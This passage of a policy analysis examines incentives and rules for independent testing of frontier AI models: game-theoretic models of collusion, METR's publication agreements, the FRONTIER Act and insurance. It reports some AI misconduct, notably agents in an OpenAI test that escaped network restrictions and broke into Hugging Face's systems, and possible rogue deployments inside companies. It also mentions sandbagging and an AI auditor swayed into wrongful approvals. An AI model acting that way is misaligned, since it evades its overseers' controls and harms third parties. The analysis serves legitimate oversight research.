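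These figures assume that extra tests are free. At the game's fee of 5, another test of an unsafe model wouldn't be worth buying, because it would bring in only 4 on average. Fees therefore offer some protection against this kind of selection. An evaluator that charges no fee has to rely instead on publishing all its results or limiting how many times a developer can try.

### What evaluators agree to

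One well-known evaluator, METR, accepts no money from AI companies, while another takes the opposite approach. METR also can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But in an earlier fundraising post, Barnes, of METR, wrote that it was open to donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

Apollo Research generally charges the market rate, because it believes evaluators should be fairly paid. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo's safeguards against conflicts of interest. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer don't take part in evaluating it.

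METR still depends on developers even though it refuses their fees, because it needs their permission to test an unreleased model. Developers also give it substantial free use of their models for its own research. Several of its agreements have given the developer some control over what METR could publish.

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR reports |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to review and approve the report | No change to conclusions or tone |
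| Review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication | No redactions |
| Assessment of risks inside four companies, early 2026 | Each company could withdraw silently or redact its own information, but could not veto the final report | Redactions removed some supporting detail |

METR had accepted OpenAI's approval as a condition for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, as it later did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sato, also of METR, listed what METR had redacted from the public version of its GPT-5 evaluation: details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

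In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A veto can matter even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator may leave out whatever it expects the developer to reject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in the third row of the table, covers risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some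 cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

This is direct evidence that dependence affects what an evaluator writes, but it is less clear whether it is also evidence of leniency. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions, which were not reassuring. It judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. But METR decided which claims were weak and marginal, and readers can't check those decisions without seeing what it left out.

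Companies could withdraw silently, and a company that expected the worst findings would have had the strongest reason to do so. Four companies stayed in, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth began the process and left.

These terms seem to be getting stricter. METR says that companies no longer having a veto over the final report is a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, and it wants developers to control only the redactions in its reviews. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which reveal little about a developer's internal systems. Evaluators have had a closer look in the first embedded assessments, where they work inside the company, but these assessments have so far been few, short and narrow.

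### A critical review that Anthropic could have blocked

The second row of the table is the best evidence that a dependent evaluator can still be strict. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

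Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff. In the most important question, Anthropic asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% or 45% would have given the same answer. Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

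METR objected that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It also learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, which made Anthropic's summary inaccurate.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but didn't use it. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The two organisations exchanged drafts for about a month. METR then published two versions of the review, one based on the original report and one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see which criticisms METR dropped and why.

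Still, this was an easier test of independence than it might have been. METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it based this view on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The model had also been on the market for months. Anthropic therefore accepted criticism of its reasoning but did not face a verdict that would have kept a model off the market. The model of testing in the earlier sections depends on whether an evaluator would deliver that verdict and be invited back.

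The embedded assessment that METR carried out at Anthropic in March 2026 has a similar limitation. Charnock and colleagues report that it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. But a member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the exercise, and a company that asks someone to attack its defences presumably wants to know where they are weak. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host might therefore have looked just as hard.

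### When a test causes the harm

In July 2026, during an internal safety test, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August incident report. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

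In this case, OpenAI both built the model and ran the test, so no outside evaluator shared responsibility. If an outside contractor had run the test, fault would have been much harder to assign. The developer might have trained the model carelessly, the contractor might have built an insecure test environment, or each might have assumed that the other had checked the network settings. The public would see the same break-in whatever the cause, as with failures after release.

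The model under test may also differ from the one customers use. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. Evaluators need such versions to find out what a model can do, but an escape by one would be weak evidence of whether the developer had protected the released product properly.

An accident during a test also suggests that the evaluator is strict, because a lenient evaluator doesn't run demanding tests and so can't lose control of one. A model that causes harm after release, by contrast, may have had a lenient evaluator. Treating the two kinds of accident alike could therefore discourage honesty. In the licensing example, a visible failure follows 5% of strict tests and 25% of lenient ones, and the discount factor is 0.9. If strict tests also go wrong 5% of the time, and the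 regulator withdraws the licence for that too, a strict evaluator's chance of losing its licence in each round rises to almost 10%. The expected loss from skipping a test then falls from 3.41 to 2.01, which is less than the 2.25 the evaluator gains by skipping it, so the evaluator is better off skipping it.

### Language models as players

A simulation lets researchers rerun an industry under different rules. Dave and colleagues simulate six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and users over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, the developers, the regulator and the investors follow fixed rules. In others, language models make their decisions, each playing an institution such as a developer's strategy team.

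In one experiment, Dave and colleagues made the evaluator a company that earns fees from developers. Developers that paid could enter up to ten versions of a model per round, have only the best score count, and get early information about how new benchmarks would be scored. The researchers ran this arrangement twice with language models and compared it with two runs without it. In both comparisons, the arrangement widened the gap between the models' published scores and how well they served users, but only by about 0.01, when typical scores are about 0.7.

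That is a small effect for a simulation this variable. On a similar measure, the gap ranged from −0.009 to 0.073 across three runs of the standard arrangement that used the same language model and differed only in their random events. Dave and colleagues removed some of this variation by matching the random events in the runs they compared, and they claim to have found only the direction of the effect. Other results changed with the method. Large developers lost ground when language models made the decisions and gained ground when fixed rules did, although neither change was statistically established.

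The experiment also can't show whether dependence makes evaluators lenient, because its evaluator never chooses between strictness and leniency. The researchers introduced the extra entries and the early information, and extra entries raise the best score by arithmetic alone. The simulation has no competing evaluators, no rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and no way for an evaluator to gain or lose a reputation, which are some of the main influences on an evaluator's honesty in the theories of repeated dealings.

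Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), a blog post, describes an experiment on something closer to leniency as the testing game defines it. One AI model justified a decision and another audited it, in 150 cases involving purchasing, access to systems, or the approval of a new AI model. In every case the evidence fell slightly short of what the policy required. The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the model defending the decision could then respond before the auditor gave its final verdict.

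The auditor often spotted the missing evidence and then approved the decision anyway. In 12% of cases, it moved from suspicion to approval, sometimes with caveats, although the first model's response contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to mistake a polished explanation for evidence reduced this rate to 4%. When the first model could not respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions.

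By the formula for clean trials, seeing no wrongful approvals in only 25 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. If the true rate had been 12%, there would still have been about a 4% chance of seeing none. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the chance to respond mattered.

Human evaluators also hear the developer's side before they finish a report, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's survey. The experiment suggests checking whether a softer final verdict rests on new evidence or only on a new description of the old evidence. Readers can apply this check to METR's review because METR published two versions. The criticisms METR dropped were ones it expected Anthropic to address by correcting the report.

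But the AI auditor had no income to protect and no client to keep, so its changes of mind can't show how an organisation responds to those pressures. Dave and colleagues also caution that in any such simulation, a language model may repeat patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the situation. Accounts of audit scandals are presumably common in that data. They add that groups of simulated actors tend to behave more alike than real ones, and that different instructions might produce different results. Experiments like these are more informative about AI models that work as auditors than about the organisations that employ them.

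### What nobody has measured

To estimate how often evaluators are lenient, researchers would need to follow the same pairs of developers and evaluators over time and have someone independent repeat the tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the closest thing to a record of repeated dealings, a list of 15 reports on AI models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. Of those 12, nine cover OpenAI models, from March 2023 to June 2026, and five cover Anthropic models, including two that cover both companies.

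Even if an independent body repeated every test in the nine reports and found no leniency, the true rate of leniency could still be as high as 28%. If it repeated all of the roughly 166 outside evaluations in the funding map and again found none, that limit would fall below 2%, provided the evaluations were independent of one another. No one has published a programme of re-tests on anything like that scale.

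The other three reports on METR's list cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which had no part in the evaluations. METR has therefore worked both with and without developers' cooperation, much as Gujarat's audit firms worked under old and new rules at the same time. But METR's reports allow a much weaker comparison because the models differ as well as the arrangements, so a harsher report on DeepSeek might only mean that its model was worse. A better comparison would evaluate the same model twice, first in partnership with its developer and then after release, when an evaluator no longer needs the developer's permission.

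Even then, a different result wouldn't prove that the first evaluator had been lenient, because honest evaluators can differ as much as METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did. A study of leniency would also have to examine the first evaluator's working records to check whether it ran the tests it described and reported what it found. The confidentiality agreements that keep drafts and redactions private usually cover those records too.

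## Which audit and disclosure rules favour honest testing?

Regulators have to choose rules for AI evaluation without knowing how often evaluators are lenient. They can still work out which payoff or signal each rule changes, and whether the change favours honesty.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private evaluator, for continuing assessments.

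### Who selects and pays the evaluator

In the illustrative game, an evaluator loses repeat business worth 2.5 whenever it fails a model. A regulator could remove this loss by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The table shows the effect with 30% re-checks. Each cell gives the developer's payoff, then the evaluator's. In the last column, developers also stop giving lenient evaluators the side benefit worth 2.

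| Developer | Evaluator | Original game | Failing a model costs no business | No side benefit either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Strict | 6, 2.75 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |
| Cuts corners | Strict | 4, 1.5 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Careful | Lenient | 7, 2 | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Cuts corners | Lenient | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 10, 2 |

If evaluators lose no business by failing a model, the collusive equilibrium survives, because an evaluator facing a careless developer still earns 4 by being lenient and 3 by being strict. But the honest equilibrium becomes risk-dominant, because the product of the two sides' losses from deviating is larger there. A developer that deviates from the honest equilibrium loses 2 and an evaluator loses 1, for a product of 2, while in the collusive equilibrium each loses 1, for a product of 1. Evaluators now become lenient only when more than half of developers cut corners, up from 23% when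 failing a model loses them business.

If the side benefit disappears too, a strict evaluator earns 3 and a lenient one earns 2, whatever the developer does. The evaluator therefore tests strictly, developers respond by taking care, and only the honest equilibrium remains.

Banning the side benefit without changing who selects the evaluator achieves less. The evaluator still loses business when it fails a model, and the developer keeps the 2 it used to give the evaluator, so collusion becomes less valuable to the evaluator but more valuable to the developer. The product of the two parties' losses from deviating is then 1.5 in both equilibria, so neither is risk-dominant.

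Payment reform also makes better tests more useful. At a 30% re-check rate, it lowers the detection rate needed for honest testing to prevail in the long run from 80% to 50%, partly because evaluators no longer lose business by using more sensitive tests.

Even with the reform, strict testing is worthwhile only if the re-check rate is above 20%. Both sides still earn more from collusion than from honesty unless the side benefit disappears. A regulator may struggle to prevent every such benefit, because a developer can offer jobs to the evaluator's staff or give the evaluator free use of its models for other research.

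The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their auditors. It bars them from tying an annual auditor's pay to the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. In the game, the evaluator already receives a fee of 5 whatever the verdict, so a ban on conditional fees would change nothing. The evaluator's incentive to be lenient comes from the prospect of winning the next contract.

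### Re-checks on a fixed schedule or on suspicion

The chance of a re-check lowers the expected payoff from leniency by that chance times the penalty. A 30% chance of a fine of 10 therefore deters as well as a 15% chance of a fine of 20, provided evaluators can pay the larger fine. A regulator must also decide whether to set the number of re-checks in advance or re-check only when something looks wrong.

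*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares peer review with public inspection in financial auditing. American auditors once mainly reviewed each other's work. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), took over inspecting audits of listed companies. Peers know more about the work, but a public inspector can more credibly commit to a given amount of checking.

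In the model, an investment project is good or bad with equal probability. The harder an auditor works, the more likely it is to spot a bad project. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, an inspector can pay to investigate, and the auditor suffers a penalty if the inspector finds that the project is bad. Under "judgment", the inspector receives a private clue about the project and then decides how hard to investigate. Under "commitment", the inspector receives no clue and decides how hard to investigate before the auditor starts work.

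Commitment helps because more checking can't make the auditor work harder once the audit is over, so an inspector that hasn't committed has a reason to save money by checking less. To see the difference in a numerical example solved from the model's equations, suppose the auditor's penalty is 0.8 times its cost parameter and the investors' stake is half the inspector's cost parameter.

| Inspector | Chance of exposing a bad project that the auditor passed | Share of bad projects the auditor catches |
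|---|---|---|
| Judgment with a useless clue | 24% | 10% |
| Commitment | 32% | 13% |
| Judgment with a perfect clue | 50% | 20% |

Gao and colleagues prove that judgment is better for investors than commitment only if the clue is informative enough. Higher checking costs favour commitment, because an inspector that relies on judgment is then reluctant to follow up its suspicions. Commitment also gains an advantage when auditors are easier to motivate, because an inspector using its judgment expects them to work harder and so checks less.

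Both points favour fixed schedules for AI at present. Repeating a frontier safety test is expensive, and a regulator's clues are weak because even strict evaluators pass many unsafe models. However, the result doesn't cover an evaluator that hides a fault, because auditors in the formal model may be lazy but always report what they find.

The FRONTIER Act leaves extra assessments to the judgment of the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could order one at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill sets no minimum number and doesn't require a different evaluator to do the work. Evaluators and developers would have to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years, which would let an inspector check whether a test took place. The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator a more direct power, because the European Commission can evaluate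 a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards with government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If such a body published a minimum re-check rate and kept to it, evaluators would know the odds of being re-checked before deciding whether to do the work.

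### What a licensed evaluator can lose

The penalty matters as much as the chance of a re-check. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day, but a licensed evaluator would mainly risk losing its licence. The evaluator would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, unless a victim could show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary to attract evaluators, but it removes a penalty that could deter leniency.

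The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models that the evaluator had verified did not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception protects an honest evaluator whose client ignores its advice, but not one whose careful test missed the fault. It also gives evaluators a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which may make it hard for readers to tell real warnings from defensive ones.

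The threat of losing a licence works better the sooner failures come to light. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the government waited for such an incident, even a lenient evaluator could expect to keep its licence for many years. Extra assessments could reveal inadequate safeguards much earlier.

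### Rotation

Rotation limits how long the same developer and evaluator can work together, which weakens a corrupt bargain because the bargain depends on the two meeting again. With a discount factor of 0.9, random assignment between two evaluators would be enough to undermine the developer's promise.

In the last engagement of a fixed term with a known end, the evaluator has no repeat business to lose and no reason to trust the developer's promise of a reward. With 30% re-checks, it earns 3 by being strict and 2 by being lenient. But if the developer can dismiss it earlier in the term, the pressure to be lenient remains until the last engagement. A rotation rule therefore needs to protect evaluators from dismissal as well as limit their terms.

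Gujarat's old three-year limit on auditors didn't stop false readings. Plants still chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor known for leniency could expect to find another client. The FRONTIER Act's audit and verification sections don't require auditor rotation. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before staff move between developers and auditors in either direction. The wait makes the promise of a future job less valuable as a reward.

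Frequent rotation also means that evaluators must keep learning new systems. Because only a few organisations can test frontier models, rotation may soon pair the same developer and evaluator again.

### Publishing every test agreed in advance

A developer that can quietly obtain several tests and publish only the best result has less reason to take care. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to register each test before it starts and publish the result whatever it is.

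Extra tests then become useful evidence. Suppose a model must pass at least two of three independent, published tests instead of a single test. A safe model's chance of success would rise from 90% to 97%, while an unsafe model's would fall from 40% to 35%. Leaving fees aside, the developer's gain from taking care would rise from 2 to 3.2.

A registration rule can fail if a developer and a friendly evaluator try out the test before registering it. The evaluator could also register a test so narrow that the result is never in doubt. Registration makes the narrow scope visible, but somebody still has to object to it.

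The FRONTIER Act contains part of this rule. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would have to publish every assessment of catastrophic risk made under its own safety framework, along with the results, whether or not they are favourable. But the bill doesn't require developers to register tests in advance, and because they write the frameworks, they would have some influence over which tests the requirement covers.

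Licensed evaluators would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer could no longer withdraw silently or veto a report, which some of METR's agreements have allowed. The evaluator would have seven days to report that an earlier reassuring finding no longer held. Developers would publish redacted copies and explain the redactions, and the Under Secretary could review any that seemed excessive. An evaluator could still show a developer a draft and soften it before submission.

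### Private and randomised tests

Publishing the questions before a test creates a different problem, because developers can prepare for exactly what the evaluator will measure. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that knows of others. They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society, because the developer has no reason to improve at tasks outside the set.

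One proposed remedy is to draw a task at random from a private set. A developer that doesn't know what the set contains does best to prepare for everything it thinks might be there. If it overestimates how much the evaluator knows, it may work on tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' true importance, where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a task and the distance runs from 0 to 1.

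A single task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator will want to use more, but each one it reveals teaches the developer about the next test. Truong and colleagues calculate this trade-off for a developer whose initial beliefs match the tasks' true importance. If there are N possible tasks and the evaluator reveals k in each round, then after t rounds the loss is at most

4B × kt/(kt + N).

The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee adds nothing once kt reaches a third of N. With 1,000 possible tasks, that takes about 33 rounds at 10 tasks a round, but only 3 or 4 rounds at 100. Using 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the score's typical error to about a third. The evaluator can avoid this trade-off only by continually adding tasks as it learns what it has missed, and drawing new questions from the same distribution isn't enough.

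By the same reasoning, a developer that can't predict a safety test has a reason to take care everywhere, not only where it expects questions. However, Truong and colleagues assume an evaluator that acts in society's interest, and a lenient one could use secrecy to conceal an easy test. A regulator could guard against this by holding a sealed copy of the test and publishing it once the evaluator has retired it. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, similarly concludes that better monitoring of AI agents gives the designer more options, but that fully disclosing the results need not be best.

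### Tuning every model before the test

Evaluators can also make special preparation less valuable by giving every model the same preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which developers compete for places on a public ranking, and each can train its AI model specifically for the benchmark at a cost.

Chen and colleagues find that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium in which each developer settles on one amount of training. Suppose two models are almost equally good and only the top one earns a reward. The weaker model's developer can overtake its rival with a little extra training, and the rival can respond with a little more. When the race becomes too expensive, one developer gives up. The other no longer needs its extra training and cuts back, so the race can begin again.

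Under "tune-before-test", the evaluator first trains every model on the same small set of task data. Further training then brings much smaller gains, so overtaking a better model takes more effort than the higher rank is worth. Under mild conditions, the only equilibrium is one where developers do no special preparation and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. In a case study where the evaluator gave each model 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

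In a safety test, tuning a model on dangerous tasks could uncover abilities that ordinary prompting misses. But the evaluator would need permission to train the model and would have to keep the resulting, more dangerous version secure. The theorem also concerns rankings among developers that all want high scores, whereas a safety verdict usually depends on a fixed threshold, and a developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous skill. Tuning might still counter deliberate underperformance, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

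### Protecting people who report collusion

An employee who knows that an evaluator skipped a test can report it even if inspectors miss it. Suppose inspectors re-check 30% of tests and insiders report 5% of the skipped tests that the re-checks miss. The chance of exposure then rises from 30% to 33.5%, just enough to make honesty the long-run outcome in a large industry. Removing the collusive equilibrium altogether would require a reporting rate of 36%.

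Legal protection for informants raises the reporting rate by reducing what they stand to lose. It matters most in a small field, where a developer or evaluator could easily guess who had spoken. It can do less about tacit collusion, because there may be no secret agreement to reveal, and an evaluator's staff may sincerely believe that a narrow test was the best they could do in three weeks.

A June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* put independent verification and whistleblower protections under the same heading. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that framework, would create a confidential channel for anyone to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers stolen models, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk and some kinds of deception by a model, but not an evaluator skipping its tests, so the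 channel would be poorly suited to reporting collusion.

### How independent is independent enough?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that show how much an audit relied on the developer's word, whereas regulators often treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they recommend that the leading developers move to the next one soon. The two highest aren't yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer.

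Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and developers to accept standard terms of engagement so that they can't shop for a favourable auditor. Disclosure changes the game's payoffs only if customers or regulators discount the verdict of an evaluator with financial ties to the developer, which makes a collusive pass less valuable. Standard terms could change the evaluator's payoff directly, by limiting how far a developer can punish it for a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer, but don't require a particular payment system for independence.

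Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, include payment in their audit grades. Their protocol covers audits of AI agents, including audits by other AI systems. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share components, and who could have altered the evidence. The table gives the grades for control and evidence.

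| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation reviews itself | Nothing: it is the AI system's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same management | Interference by the AI system, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Changes after somebody has sealed the record |
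| 3 | An auditor that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication before the record exists |

Gujarat's reform raised its auditors' grade for control from 2 to 3, while a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would reach only 2. The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, so an evaluator that the government appointed and paid would still get a 1 overall if it relied on logs that the developer could edit. Payment reform gives the evaluator a reason to report honestly, but those logs could still be false.

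Shared components matter because similar AI systems tend to miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 16% of faults, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%. At that correlation, no number of similar reviewers is worth more than two independent ones. A regulator that used one AI model both to test and to re-check would therefore learn less than it expected. In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's examples, a conventional internal audit finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The example assumes, among other values, that 90% of failures are shared, so the 5.9% illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate.

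Even a secure record can mislead if it covers only part of what happened. The protocol therefore calls for auditors to state whether each observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what they excluded. An evaluator who chose a convenient scope would then have to state that scope in writing.

### The dispute over licensed private evaluators

Supporters of licensed evaluators start by arguing that outsiders can find out little about AI developers' tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point to the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's announcement. The public knows about the break-ins because both companies chose to disclose them.

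Freedman and Hadfield argue that licensing would create a market for verification and shift expertise away from developers. Supporters also contend that private evaluators understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster because they face competition. Freedman is himself an advocate and runs Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation of this kind.

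AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay these evaluators. The illustrative game supports the objection. Competition can improve evaluators' methods, but it can also reward leniency if developers choose their evaluators. Licensing counters this only if lenient evaluators have a good chance of losing their licences.

The two positions are compatible, because a government can license private evaluators and also assign them to developers. That would keep the expertise Freedman and Hadfield want while removing the incentive problem raised in AI Frontiers. It would weaken competition for clients, so the licensing body would have to reward good methods another way, such as by assigning more work to evaluators whose results held up when re-checked.

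Some industry critics think the proposed system already goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 and was still pending there on September 9.

States have moved faster. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five evaluators. Their certification would help a developer defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. This legal benefit makes a pass more valuable, which gives developers more reason to take care if evaluators are strict, but also more reason to pay for leniency. With so few approved evaluators, developers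 would have less choice, but each evaluator might depend heavily on one or two clients.

California's SB 813 is now Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, although AI Frontiers says that it failed. The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on August 30 and the governor approved it on September 9.

The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption. The law requires a state agency to act by January 1, 2028 on selecting and regulating evaluators, to consult working groups and to report to the legislature. Approved evaluators must report to the state every year.

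The final summary also omits a condition from earlier versions of the bill, which would have taken effect only if a separate bill, AB 1405, became law. A California State Assembly committee analysis of one earlier version described the evaluators as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model went beyond the legal minimum. The enacted law creates a process for approving evaluators, but its summary mentions no duty for developers to hire one. The law's effect on honesty will depend largely on how the agency handles selection, payment and re-checks.

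### Insurers who bear the losses

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that has to pay when a model causes harm loses its own money if it trusts a lenient test. It can hire evaluators to find faults before it sets a premium, and an evaluator that misses them may lose its contract, so evaluators would have a commercial incentive to be strict.

The game shows how large the insurer's stake has to be. A strict test costs 2 and catches 60% of unsafe models. If an unsafe release costs the insurer L on average, testing a careless developer is worthwhile when 0.6L is more than 2, or L is above 3.33. But an insurer doesn't know which developers are careless. If a share x of them cuts corners, testing pays only when

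0.6xL > 2.

With L at 20, the insurer would stop testing once fewer than 17% of developers cut corners. More developers could then start cutting corners, just as crime returns in the inspection game when inspectors check less. An insurer could avoid this by writing a test of every new model into its contracts, which is the advantage of commitment that Gao and colleagues describe.

An insurer also considers only the losses it might have to pay. If a catastrophe would cause 1,000 in damage but the policy or the insurer's capital limits the payment to 20, the insurer will test as though the damage were 20. When disasters are rare, a careless insurer can charge low premiums and profit for years before a large claim arrives. Regulators would have to make sure insurers held enough capital to pay.

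Laws that protect certified developers from lawsuits would weaken this scheme. The less a court can award against a developer, the less its insurer has to lose from a lenient test. The early version of SB 813 would have had this effect, and Connecticut's more limited protection could have a smaller one.

Insurers may also need the evaluators they would replace before they can start. Freedman and Hadfield argue that catastrophic AI risk is hard to insure today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment to base prices on. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle these requests quickly. If insurance became mandatory before insurers could judge the risk, developers might be unable to buy cover, or insurers might set prices with little regard to how careful each developer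 is. Developers would then have no financial reason to welcome a strict test.
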